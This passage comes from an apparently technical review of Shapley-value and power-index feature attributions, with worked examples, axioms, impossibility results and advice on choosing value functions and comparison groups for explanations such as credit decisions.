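- Deegan–Packel (1978): each minimal winning set gets an equal part of the total and divides it equally among its members.
- Holler–Packel (1983): the number of minimal winning sets that contain a player, scaled here so that the scores add up to 1.

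Feature 1 turns five losing coalitions into winning ones: the empty set, {2}, {3}, {4} and {3, 4}. Their Shapley weights are 1/4 for the empty set and 1/12 for each other coalition, so feature 1's Shapley–Shubik index is 7/12. Feature 2 is decisive for {3}, {4} and {3, 4}, and features 3 and 4 are each decisive only for {2}. The normalised Banzhaf index is each feature's share of these ten decisive contributions, which is 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10 for features 1 to 4.

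| Index | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Holler–Packel | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Feature 1 gets more credit than feature 2 under the first two indices, the same under Deegan–Packel and less under Holler–Packel. Leave-one-out would give every feature 0, because the other three still win whichever feature is removed. ESENSC would give all the credit to feature 1, because the other features change nothing when they enter first or last.

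The gap grows if feature 2 has more possible partners. With eight partners instead of two, feature 2 is in eight minimal sets, while feature 1 is still in only one. The Deegan–Packel index is then 1/9 for feature 1 and 4/9 for feature 2. The Shapley–Shubik index still puts feature 1 ahead, at about 0.51 to 0.40. Feature 1 guarantees the prediction alone in both models, but the indices that count minimal sets give feature 2 more credit when there are more partners with which it can guarantee the prediction.

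The result can also depend on which sets one counts. To change the prediction in the original four-feature model, one must change features 1 and 2, or features 1, 3 and 4. If one counts these minimal sets instead, the Deegan–Packel scores for features 1 to 4 are 5/12, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Holler–Packel scores are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Feature 1 now has the highest score on both indices. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this pair of games to show that the choice of sets can change the scores on these two indices, and prove that it never changes Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf scores.

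### Do axioms select an index?

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, want to summarise all the minimal sufficient sets for a prediction, because showing a user just one can leave out important features. They provide axioms for the Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices without scaling. Three of the axioms are the same for both:

- A feature in no minimal set gets 0.
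- Renaming the features doesn't change their scores.
- If a feature keeps all its minimal sets and gains others, its score doesn't fall. If its minimal sets stay the same, so does its score.

The two indices differ only in their fourth axiom, which fixes the total of the scores. Setting the total to the number of minimal sets gives the Deegan–Packel index, with scores of 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2 in the example. Setting it to the number of memberships in those sets gives the Holler–Packel index, with scores of 1, 2, 1 and 1. A user who doesn't know which index to choose is unlikely to know whether the scores should add up to 3 or 5.

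Biradar and colleagues also prove that no rule can satisfy the three shared axioms if the scores must always add up to 1. If {1} is the only minimal set in one model, feature 1 gets a score of 1. If the minimal sets in another model are {1} and {2}, each feature gets 1/2 by symmetry. But feature 1 belongs to the same minimal sets in both models, so its score should be the same in both. The scores of every index in the table above always add up to 1, so each index violates at least one of these axioms.

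They propose a third score, the Responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature. In the example, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 1/2 each, even though feature 2 belongs to two minimal sets and features 3 and 4 belong to only one each.

Létoffé and colleagues compare eleven existing and new scores on nine properties and consider Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf the most interesting. Both satisfy relevance, as defined in the previous section. But computing them may require checking exponentially many sufficient sets, whereas Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel need only the minimal ones.

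The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices treat interchangeable features alike, a property called symmetry, when the minimal sets and the contributions come from the same game. Biradar and colleagues prove symmetry for both indices. Létoffé and colleagues reject it, but their counterexample takes the minimal sets from one game and the contributions from another.

Létoffé and colleagues also judge indices by examples. If the minimal sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, Holler–Packel gives each of features 2 to 5 twice the score of feature 1. They say it is apparent that feature 1 matters most, since it is sufficient alone. This is persuasive if importance means being able to fix the prediction with little help, but someone who wants to know which features appear in the most explanations would accept the Holler–Packel ranking.

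### Experiments with other indices

Biradar and colleagues tested their three scores on a deceptive classifier like the one Taufiq and colleagues used. Its predictions depended only on race for realistic inputs and on two invented columns for other inputs.

SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants. Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel ranked it first for 86.7%, and the Responsibility index for 94.6%. The Responsibility figure includes ties, and that index also ranked each invented column first or joint first for about 60% of defendants. Under a similar attack, LIME never ranked race among the top three features. Biradar and colleagues note that their scores missed race only where the classifier had mistaken a real defendant for an artificial input.

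This is good evidence for looking at sufficient sets, but not for a particular power index, because the comparison changes both the value function and the allocation rule. SHAP averages predictions over background data, while the other scores depend on which sets guarantee the prediction.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, come closer to separating the two choices. They object that a sufficiency game gives 0 to every insufficient set, even if one such set rules out many more changes in the prediction than another. Their value function starts from the minimal sets of features that can be altered to change the prediction. The weight of each minimal set is the number of inputs that differ from the explained one in exactly those features and have a different prediction. A coalition blocks a minimal set if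 it contains at least one of the set's features. The coalition's value is the total weight of the minimal sets it blocks, divided by the total number of minimal sets.

They applied both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value to this game. Each member of a set of k features with weight w gets a share proportional to w/k under Shapley and to w/2^(k − 1) under Banzhaf, so the two agree if no set has more than two members. In tests on records of criminal reoffending, the two versions often ranked the same features highest, but their rankings differed from SHAP's and from those of a score based on minimal sufficient sets. On this dataset, switching between Shapley and Banzhaf mattered less than changing what the scores measured.

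With all weights equal to 1, the Shapley version equals a Deegan–Packel score computed from the sets that could change the prediction. In the four-feature example, both give 5/12, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6. The same attributions can therefore come from the Shapley value of one game or from another index applied to a different game, so an analyst can't use the uniqueness of the Shapley value to choose between the two descriptions.

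For a single decision tree on census data, computing the new scores took less than a thousandth of the time of Kernel SHAP. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, it took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP.

### Do features vote?

Létoffé and colleagues argue that feature importance has more in common with voting power than with general cooperative games. Shapley and Shubik defined a member's power as the chance of being critical to a coalition's success. A feature can likewise be critical to whether a set of features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction. In the four-feature model, feature 1 is critical when only features 3 and 4 are known, because adding it guarantees the prediction. The analogy is exact for being critical, but the chance of being critical is harder to apply to features because it requires probabilities for the coalitions.

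Voting theory can supply these probabilities by modelling how people vote. If every voter independently votes yes with probability 1/2, each coalition of the other n − 1 voters is equally likely, and the chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf value. Suppose instead that all voters share a probability p of voting yes, and that p itself is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A particular coalition of s other voters then forms with probability

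∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dp = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!

This is the Shapley weight, so the chance of being decisive is the Shapley–Shubik index. The choice between the two indices then depends on whether voters decide independently or a shared mood moves them together. Voting records could help to show which.

Features don't choose whether to join a coalition, and their values are usually all known when someone asks for an explanation, so neither model of random voting describes anything that happens to them. An analyst can still imagine learning the values in a random order, but the predictive model and the data don't determine which order or which probabilities to use.

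Some applications have a random process of this kind. If a clinic receives test results one at a time in an effectively random order, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the probability that a particular result settles the prediction. If each result is independently available half the time, the Banzhaf value gives the probability that a particular result would settle a prediction the others leave open. If the clinic knows how often each result is actually missing, it can use those frequencies instead, and the resulting probability may match neither index.

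Voting power indices and attributions also differ in timing. Indices of a priori voting power describe the power a voting rule gives each member before anyone knows how the members will vote, and the same rule applies to every motion. An attribution explains one prediction after the input is known, and the winning coalitions can change from one input to the next.

The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices rest on other assumptions about people. Deegan and Packel assumed that only minimal winning coalitions form, and that their members split the spoils equally. This makes sense for politicians, who don't want to share the spoils with unnecessary partners. Holler treated a victory as a public good that every member of the winning coalition enjoys in full, so his index doesn't divide it. These assumptions don't apply to features, because features don't receive spoils or benefit from a victory.

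Both indices nevertheless have a plain meaning without voters. If we choose one of the four-feature model's minimal sufficient sets at random, the chance that it contains feature 2 is 2/3, which is the feature's Holler–Packel count divided by the number of sets. If we then choose one feature at random from that set, the chance of getting feature 2 is 1/3, which is its Deegan–Packel index. Someone who wants to know how often a feature would appear in a short explanation can use the first probability because it answers that question.

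## Can the attributions be justified without game theory?

The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices have a meaning outside voting. Researchers have also looked for interpretations of the Shapley value that don't rely on players or fair shares.

### The best additive fit

Suppose we want to summarise a value function with one number per feature, so that adding up the numbers for the features in S comes close to v(S) − v(∅). The match can be exact for every coalition only if the features never interact. Otherwise we can look for the closest fit. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, build on the known result that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem of this kind:

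minimise Σ over S of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φᵢ ]²

where w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of coalitions with s members. The formula for w divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so we treat their weights as infinite. The fit must then be exact for those two coalitions, which makes the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). Kernel SHAP solves this regression.

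In the three-player game from the first section, for example, w is 1/3 for every coalition of one or two players, so all six count equally in the fit. The coalition {1} is worth 4, which φ₁ = 4 would match exactly. The coalition {2, 3} is worth 2, which φ₁ = 8 would match exactly, since the three numbers must add up to 10. The best compromise is 6. Similarly, φ₂ ends up halfway between 2 and 6, and φ₃ is 0 because both of its matching values are 0. The result is the Shapley values 6, 4 and 0.

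The best fit can still be poor. Suppose a model multiplies ten features that all equal 1, and the baseline is all zeros. Each feature gets an attribution of 0.1, so the fit gives any nine features a value of 0.9, when their actual value is 0.

Different weights also produce different attributions. If single features count twice as much as pairs in the three-player game, the fit gives 5.78, 3.78 and 0.44, so the null player gets some credit. Weighting all coalitions equally, including the empty and full ones, and allowing a constant in the fit gives the Banzhaf values.

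*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses this idea to classify measures of feature importance by the coalitions they fit best. Some measures test each feature alone, others remove one feature at a time, and a third group uses all coalitions. The table applies the idea to the model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, whose coalitions have values 0, 4, 2 and 10.

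| Coalitions to fit | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one feature known | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| At most one feature absent | −4 | 8 | 6 |
| All, with equal weights | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| All, with Shapley's weights | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The first row is exact for single features but gives the pair a value of 6 instead of 10. The second is exact for the pair but gives the empty coalition a value of −4 instead of 0. An analyst who cares more about some coalitions than others therefore has a reason to choose the weights accordingly.

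Such a reason is harder to find for Shapley's weights. With ten features, a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Covert and colleagues call the weights "perhaps not intuitive" and defend them as the only ones that give their method its desirable properties. Those properties follow largely from Shapley's axioms, so this defence does not help someone who doubts that the axioms matter for explanation.

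Requiring a best fit matters more when the explanation includes scores for groups of features. Natural extensions of the four axioms then leave many possible answers, and Tsai and colleagues show that adding the best-fit requirement leaves only one, Faith-Shap. One example is a product of three features, all equal to 1 with a baseline of zeros, where only single features and pairs receive scores. An earlier index, Shapley–Taylor, gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to each feature and 1/2 to each pair. Both satisfy the extended axioms, and Faith-Shap has half the squared error, but its negative scores are hard to interpret because no feature lowers the output. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) connects another index to a different series of fits, which adds interactions one order at a time.

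### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians often write a function as a sum of main effects, which involve one feature each, and interactions, which involve several. Consider

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

where the features are independent and each has mean zero. The average prediction is 0. If we fix x₁ and average over x₂, we get x₁, so this is the main effect of feature 1. The main effect of feature 2 is x₂, and the interaction is the remaining x₁x₂. Splitting the interaction equally gives

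φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and φ₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂/2

For the input (2, 1), the main effects are 2 and 1 and the interaction is 2, so the attributions are 3 and 2. These are also the Shapley values, under both the marginal and the conditional value function.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this works in general. They require that the full coalition has the value f(x), and that v(S) depends only on the explained values of the features in S. Each such value function corresponds to exactly one way of decomposing f, and the Shapley values split every part equally among its features:

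φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

The parts are the Harsanyi dividends from the previous section, viewed as functions of x. One can also start with a decomposition and define v(S) as the sum of the parts that involve only features in S, in which case the attributions do not require a game.

However, the same function has many decompositions. The example can also be written as

f(x) = 3 + 2(x₁ − 1) + 2(x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

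For the input (2, 1), this attributes 2 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, which are the baseline Shapley values for the baseline (1, 1). One could even treat all of f as an interaction and give each feature 2.5. Choosing a decomposition is therefore equivalent to choosing a value function.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, make this choice by requiring that averaging f over the features in any set S, using their joint distribution, gives the sum of all the parts that involve no feature in S. They prove that exactly one decomposition meets this requirement, and that splitting its interactions equally gives the marginal Shapley values. But the marginal value function also handles absent features by averaging f over them in this way, so the requirement restates that value function.

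The decomposition is also useful apart from the attributions. A feature's main effect plus the constant is its partial dependence plot, a standard graph of the average prediction against that feature. Hiabu and colleagues also propose dropping every part that involves a protected feature, such as sex. If x₂ is the protected feature in the example, this leaves a model that returns x₁. Its predictions can still differ between the sexes if x₁ differs between them.

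### Interactions hidden by a single score

A decomposition identifies the interactions but doesn't justify splitting them equally, and a single total per feature can hide them. Hiabu and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), the main effect of feature 1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, which add up to a SHAP value of 0.

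They conclude that local explanations of models with correlated features need to list all interactions to be meaningful. But effects can cancel even when the features are independent. For the input (1, −1), the main effect is 1 and the half-interaction is −1, so they sum to 0.

Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley Values, which report interactions among up to n features separately. Larger interactions are hard to estimate. In tests on a checkerboard pattern, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely. They could detect an interaction among seven features, but they couldn't measure it accurately with a practical number of samples, and small samples produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

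Another option is to give interacting features one score as a group, without dividing it among them. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the example f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the features are independent and have mean zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 1, even though a small change in x₂ or x₃ would move the output twice as much as the same change in x₁. Their method gives x₂ and x₃ a joint score of 2, and x₁ a score of 1.

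This avoids an arbitrary split but gives less detail. In the small model, the two features interact, so they would form one group with a score of 10. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, all three features would share one score because feature 2 interacts with both of the others. The groups also depend on the value function. If f(x) = x₁ + x₃ and x₂ is always equal to x₃, features 2 and 3 form one group under the conditional value function but are separate under the baseline value function.

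### Recovering an additive model

If the model has no interactions, there are no joint effects to split between features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the marginal Shapley values then equal the model's main effects, however strongly the features depend on each other. They trained an additive model on census data about travel and ran Kernel SHAP on it. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

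Under the conditional value function, a model without interactions is guaranteed to have a decomposition without interactions only if the features are independent. The bike model f(x) = x₁ has no interactions, but its decomposition for a warm summer day has a constant of 0.5, main effects of 0.5 for temperature and 0.4 for season, and an interaction of −0.4. The negative interaction appears because the two features carry overlapping information.

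This justifies preferring the marginal value function without relying on causal arguments, but it doesn't justify preferring Shapley's allocation rule. Without interactions, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so leave-one-out and Banzhaf values would also recover the main effects.

### Information about the outcome

Attributions can also measure how much information each feature provides about the outcome Y that a model predicts. In SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced, v(S) is the reduction in the model's expected loss when it receives the features in S rather than none. The features outside S follow their conditional distribution given those in S.

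Suppose the model predicts probabilities and its loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the model's probabilities are correct, its expected loss with no features is the entropy H(Y), the uncertainty about Y. With the features in S, it is H(Y | Xₛ), the uncertainty that remains. Therefore

v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | Xₛ) = I(Y; Xₛ)

which is the mutual information between Y and those features. When feature i joins S, it adds I(Y; Xᵢ | Xₛ), the information it provides beyond what S already gives.

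In the bike example, suppose demand is high on every warm day and low on every cold one. Temperature alone then provides one bit of information about demand, and season alone provides 0.53 bits. Temperature adds the other 0.47 bits if season comes first, while season adds nothing if temperature comes first. The SAGE values, which describe the whole dataset rather than one day's prediction, are the averages over these two orders, 0.73 bits for temperature and 0.27 for season.

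These numbers have clear units, but information theory doesn't determine how to divide the total. The two contributions add up to one bit in either order. Averaging over the orders with equal probability is a further choice that needs a justification, such as symmetry.

The information reading also helps with the criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that SHAP and many other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model use other features. For example, suppose x₁ is the outcome plus noise and x₂ is the noise itself, so that x₁ − x₂ predicts the outcome perfectly. If the outcome and the noise are independent and normal with equal variance, x₁ alone explains half the variance in the outcome and x₂ alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, so their Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. The credit for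 x₂ would mislead someone looking for features associated with the outcome, but x₂ does provide information about it once x₁ is known.

The value v(S) equals the mutual information only if the model predicts the true probabilities. For an imperfect model, v(S) measures how much the features in S help that model predict, and a feature can increase the model's loss.

The equality also requires the conditional value function, which the SAGE algorithm does not use. The algorithm draws absent features without regard to the known ones, as *iSAGE* (2023) notes. In the bike example, this would give temperature one bit and season none. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting scores provide less insight into each feature's information and more into how the model works.

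### Building up from simple models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau build their attributions from models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside. With two features between 0 and 1, feature 1's score is the box's height if x₁ is within the horizontal range, and feature 2's score is the box's width if x₂ is within the vertical range. For an input inside a box 0.2 wide and 0.9 high, feature 1 gets 0.9 and feature 2 gets 0.2. The reasoning is that almost any value of x₂ would fall within the vertical range, so the value of x₁ matters more.

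To explain a continuous model, they cut the square into small boxes, multiply each box's attributions by the model's output there, add up the results and let the boxes shrink. In the limit, feature 1 gets the average mentioned earlier:

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This step assumes that attributions are linear in the model and that two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere get nearly equal attributions.

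More generally, the analyst chooses a measure for each feature and each explained input. A measure assigns a weight, possibly negative, to every region of the input space. The weight of a box is the feature's attribution for that box's model, and the attribution for any continuous model f is the integral of f against the measure. The Riesz–Markov theorem implies that every attribution method satisfying the two assumptions has this form.

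Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that particular measures recover known methods:

| Where the measure places its weight | Attribution of feature j |
|---|---|
| Cases that share xⱼ | E[ f(X) given Xⱼ = xⱼ ] |
| xⱼ, with each other feature drawn separately | Average of f over the product of marginals |
| xⱼ, with the other features drawn jointly | Partial dependence plot at xⱼ |

These are the values of the coalition {j} under the conditional value function, the product of marginals, and the marginal value function. They are not Shapley values, but Shapley values fit the same general form. For two features and a baseline x′, the measure for feature 1 has weight ½ at each of (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x′₂), and weight −½ at each of (x′₁, x₂) and (x′₁, x′₂). The measure therefore combines the choices of value function and allocation rule.

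The construction makes these choices explicit but doesn't determine them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing measures that score well on an evaluation metric. Their example uses recall, the share of important features that the attributions identify, for linear models whose important features are known.

Their case against the usual axioms includes a bound. Suppose attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), give unused features zero and are linear in the model. For a linear model with coefficients wⱼ, each attribution must then be wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). A smooth model is a linear function plus a remainder, so its attributions are the gradient at some point times (x − x′), plus the attributions of the remainder. On inputs between 0 and 1, the size of the latter is at most

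L × d × M/2

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the attributions react to changes in the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that any method satisfying these axioms can produce attributions similar to Gradient × Input, an older method that multiplies each feature by the slope of the output.

This bound is informative only for nearly linear models. For f(x) = x₁x₂ and baseline Shapley values, M is 1 and L is 2, so the bound is 2, although the output only ranges from 0 to 1. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Gradient × Input gives each feature 1, whereas the Shapley values are ½ each.

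They also prove that if unused features get zero, the attributions can't add up to f(x) itself for every model. A model that always returns 5 uses no features, so its attributions would all have to be zero and also add up to 5. Anyone who gives unused features zero and still wants the attributions to add up to the prediction has to measure the prediction relative to some reference.

### What can a user infer from the attributions?

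If attributions let people answer questions about a model, that could justify them however they were derived. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem limits this defence for yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour near one input, such as whether the output is rising.

Imagine a procedure that looks at the attributions and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes among all models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering no among all models for which no is correct. A person who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no procedure based on complete and linear attributions can do better than this:

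sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

They use "complete" to mean efficient. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour can change elsewhere without changing near the input being explained, and the reference inputs must not all lie near that input.

Adding a single neural network unit to a simple model shows why the theorem holds. Let f(x) = x, with the input 1 and the baseline 0, so the feature's attribution is 1. Now add c × max(0, 1 − 2x) to the model. This term is zero whenever x is at least ½, so the model still has a slope of 1 near the input. But its output at the baseline is now c, so the attribution is 1 − c, which can be any number depending on the choice of c. The same change can give a model that falls near the input the same attribution as one that rises there, so no procedure that uses only the attribution can distinguish the two models.

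The result also covers finding features that a model should not rely on and advising people how to get a different decision. The theorem concerns the worst case, but average results were also poor in the experiments described earlier.

One reply is to restrict the possible models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model might be. The paper proves that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, and derives conditions under which explanation methods become informative. The bound from Taimeskhanov and Garreau also suggests that restricting the models helps. If a model is nearly linear, each attribution is close to the slope times the distance from the baseline, so its sign can reveal the direction of the slope.

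Attributions at several inputs can also reveal more about a model than a single attribution. The earlier models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² have the same attribution at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 their attributions are 0.9 and 1.17, which correctly suggests that f is rising and g is falling. With one feature, computing the second attribution amounts to running the model at a second input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

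The attributions may also do better on questions closer to what they measure. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity with many units, few of them active at once. Using 100 sentences, it compares SHAP scores computed for each sentence with scores averaged over many sentences, checking both against the effects of switching features off. The per-sentence scores were better at predicting the direction of an effect, even among features active in that sentence. They were also better at ranking features by importance, but only when inactive features were included. Switching a feature off is a large change, similar to moving it to a baseline, so this result doesn't conflict with a theorem about small changes.

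The theorem limits what people can infer from methods that satisfy its requirements. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods must therefore disagree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result closer to that description. When features are collinear, meaning one is close to a linear function of others, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and ranking a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. They checked their proofs by computer and propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

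### Do these justifications settle the value function?

In the bike example, the attributions (0.5, 0) are the best additive fit to the marginal value function, and (0.3, 0.2) are the best fit to the conditional one. Each pair also comes from a valid decomposition of the same model, and from a suitable choice of measures. The information reading requires the conditional value function, but only because its purpose is to measure what the features reveal about the outcome. Recovering additive models favours the marginal one, because the purpose there is to match the model's formula. In both cases the purpose determines the value function, so people who disagree about the purpose will still disagree about the attributions.

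Only the direct approach of Bilodeau and colleagues avoids choosing a value function. Someone who wants to know whether the bike model's prediction would change if the temperature were "cold" can change that entry and run the model again. This doesn't produce Shapley values, so there are none to justify.

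## How should a value function be chosen and reported for a given question?

Anyone who wants Shapley values for a prediction has to make six choices: the question, the output to explain, the comparison group, the features that count as players, the treatment of absent features and the allocation rule. It helps to make them in that order, because choosing the question often determines several of the others. For example, someone who asks why a bank refused them but accepted other people has already chosen the refusal as the output and the people the bank accepted as the comparison group.

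Il Idrissi and colleagues give a shorter recipe. The analyst chooses a quantity worth studying, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are known, then an efficient allocation rule. The requirement on the value function excludes very little, since the baseline, marginal and conditional value functions all meet it when the quantity is a prediction. The recipe also has no step for choosing the comparison group, which determines v(∅) and therefore the total divided among the features.

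### Questions about the model and about the world

*Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, separates questions about a model from questions about the world the model describes. Its example is a model that predicts loan defaults from the loan amount and the applicant's income and savings. An applicant might ask, "What if I resubmit the form and say my income is X?" That question is about the model, and only the income entry changes. If the applicant asks, "What if I increase my income to X?", the question is about the world, and the savings may change too, because someone who saves a fixed share of their income would have more in the bank.

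### The output to explain

A classifier can return a score, a probability or a decision, and the attributions for these can disagree even about a feature's sign. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive formulas for a probit model, which adds up a score and converts it to a probability with the standard normal curve. Suppose the score is 1 + x₁ + x₂, and the model accepts a case if the score is at least 0. The features are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. For the input (−0.1, 0), their formulas give:

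| Output explained | Average | This case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Decision (1 = accept) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Feature 1 is slightly below average, so it lowers the score. But it raises the probability, because learning that x₁ is close to its average rules out most of the very low scores. Those scores lower the average probability more than the very high ones raise it, since a probability can't exceed 1. The features are independent, so the choice between marginal and conditional values doesn't cause this disagreement.

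The scale on which the analyst averages matters too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a case whose log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is about 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Two analysts who both report log-odds can therefore be using different value functions, if one averages log-odds and the other averages probabilities and then converts the result.

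A bank that forecasts its losses needs probabilities, while a refused applicant usually wants to know about the decision. Kumar and Chandran point out that attributions for decisions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Log-odds are the raw output of many classifiers, but probabilities are easier to communicate. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the important features ranked differently on the two scales.

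### The comparison group

Suppose a linear credit score gives income a weight of 0.01, and an applicant has an income of 50 (in thousands). The mean income is 40 among all applicants and 60 among approved ones. With all applicants as background data, income's attribution is 0.01 × (50 − 40) = +0.1. With only approved applicants, it is 0.01 × (50 − 60) = −0.1. Both are correct, because the applicant earns more than the average applicant and less than the average approved one.

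Merrick and Taly argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking for the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately. If a program gives a student's work a B+, a useful explanation compares it with work that got an A− instead of with everyone's. They also trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. It gave a high-income borrower whom it would reject a score of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones.

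| Feature | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The main reason is the same in both columns, but three features count against the borrower in one and seem irrelevant in the other.

The main reason given for a credit refusal can also change with the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and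 used 27% of their credit on average. The law doesn't settle which comparison to use. The official guidance on Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describes comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

Comparing a person only with similar people removes from the explanation whatever they have in common. This can be what the reader wants. Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* gives the example of predicting the 15-year mortality risk of a 75-year-old man, for whom a comparison with the general population is clinically irrelevant. But in an audit for sex bias, comparing women only with other women would hide the effect of sex, which is the feature under investigation.

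An average attribution can hide large individual attributions even when the background group is well chosen. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bike rentals in one hour, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals. When they compared the prediction with one background row at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons, but its positive and negative values mostly cancelled out in the average. They recommend reporting the spread of the attributions, or sorting the background rows into clusters that give similar attributions. In their model of US incomes, capital gains had an average attribution of −0.03 for one person, but −0.70 compared with a cluster that made up 4.4% of the data.

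The sample of background rows can also affect the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with different random samples of 100 rows while keeping the model and the input fixed. For one person whom a model confidently refused credit, two runs had no top-three features in common. Summarising the background data by cluster centres made the runs more alike, but the results could differ sharply from those for the full training data, because the centres amount to a different comparison group. Hwang and colleagues note that they couldn't always control the software's random choice of coalitions, so the background rows may not explain all the variation.

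Confidence intervals show how imprecise an attribution can be when it is computed from few background rows. Merrick and Taly's 95% interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals with 100 background rows, and from 0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

### The features that count as players

Some columns make sense only together. In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit data, utilization is the balance divided by the credit limit. Replacing only one of the three would create an impossible record, so they treat all three as one player. Pliatsika recommends the same grouping when the model stores a category as several 0/1 columns. Otherwise, the software can evaluate a record that lists someone as both owning and renting their home.

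When features are grouped into one player, the group's Shapley value may not equal the sum of its members' separate values. For a product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets 1/3. If the first two form one player, that player gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. A group's score also doesn't show which member is responsible. Sudjianto and Burakov note that an applicant can't tell from a positive score for revolving credit whether the trouble is a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

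### Absent features and the allocation rule

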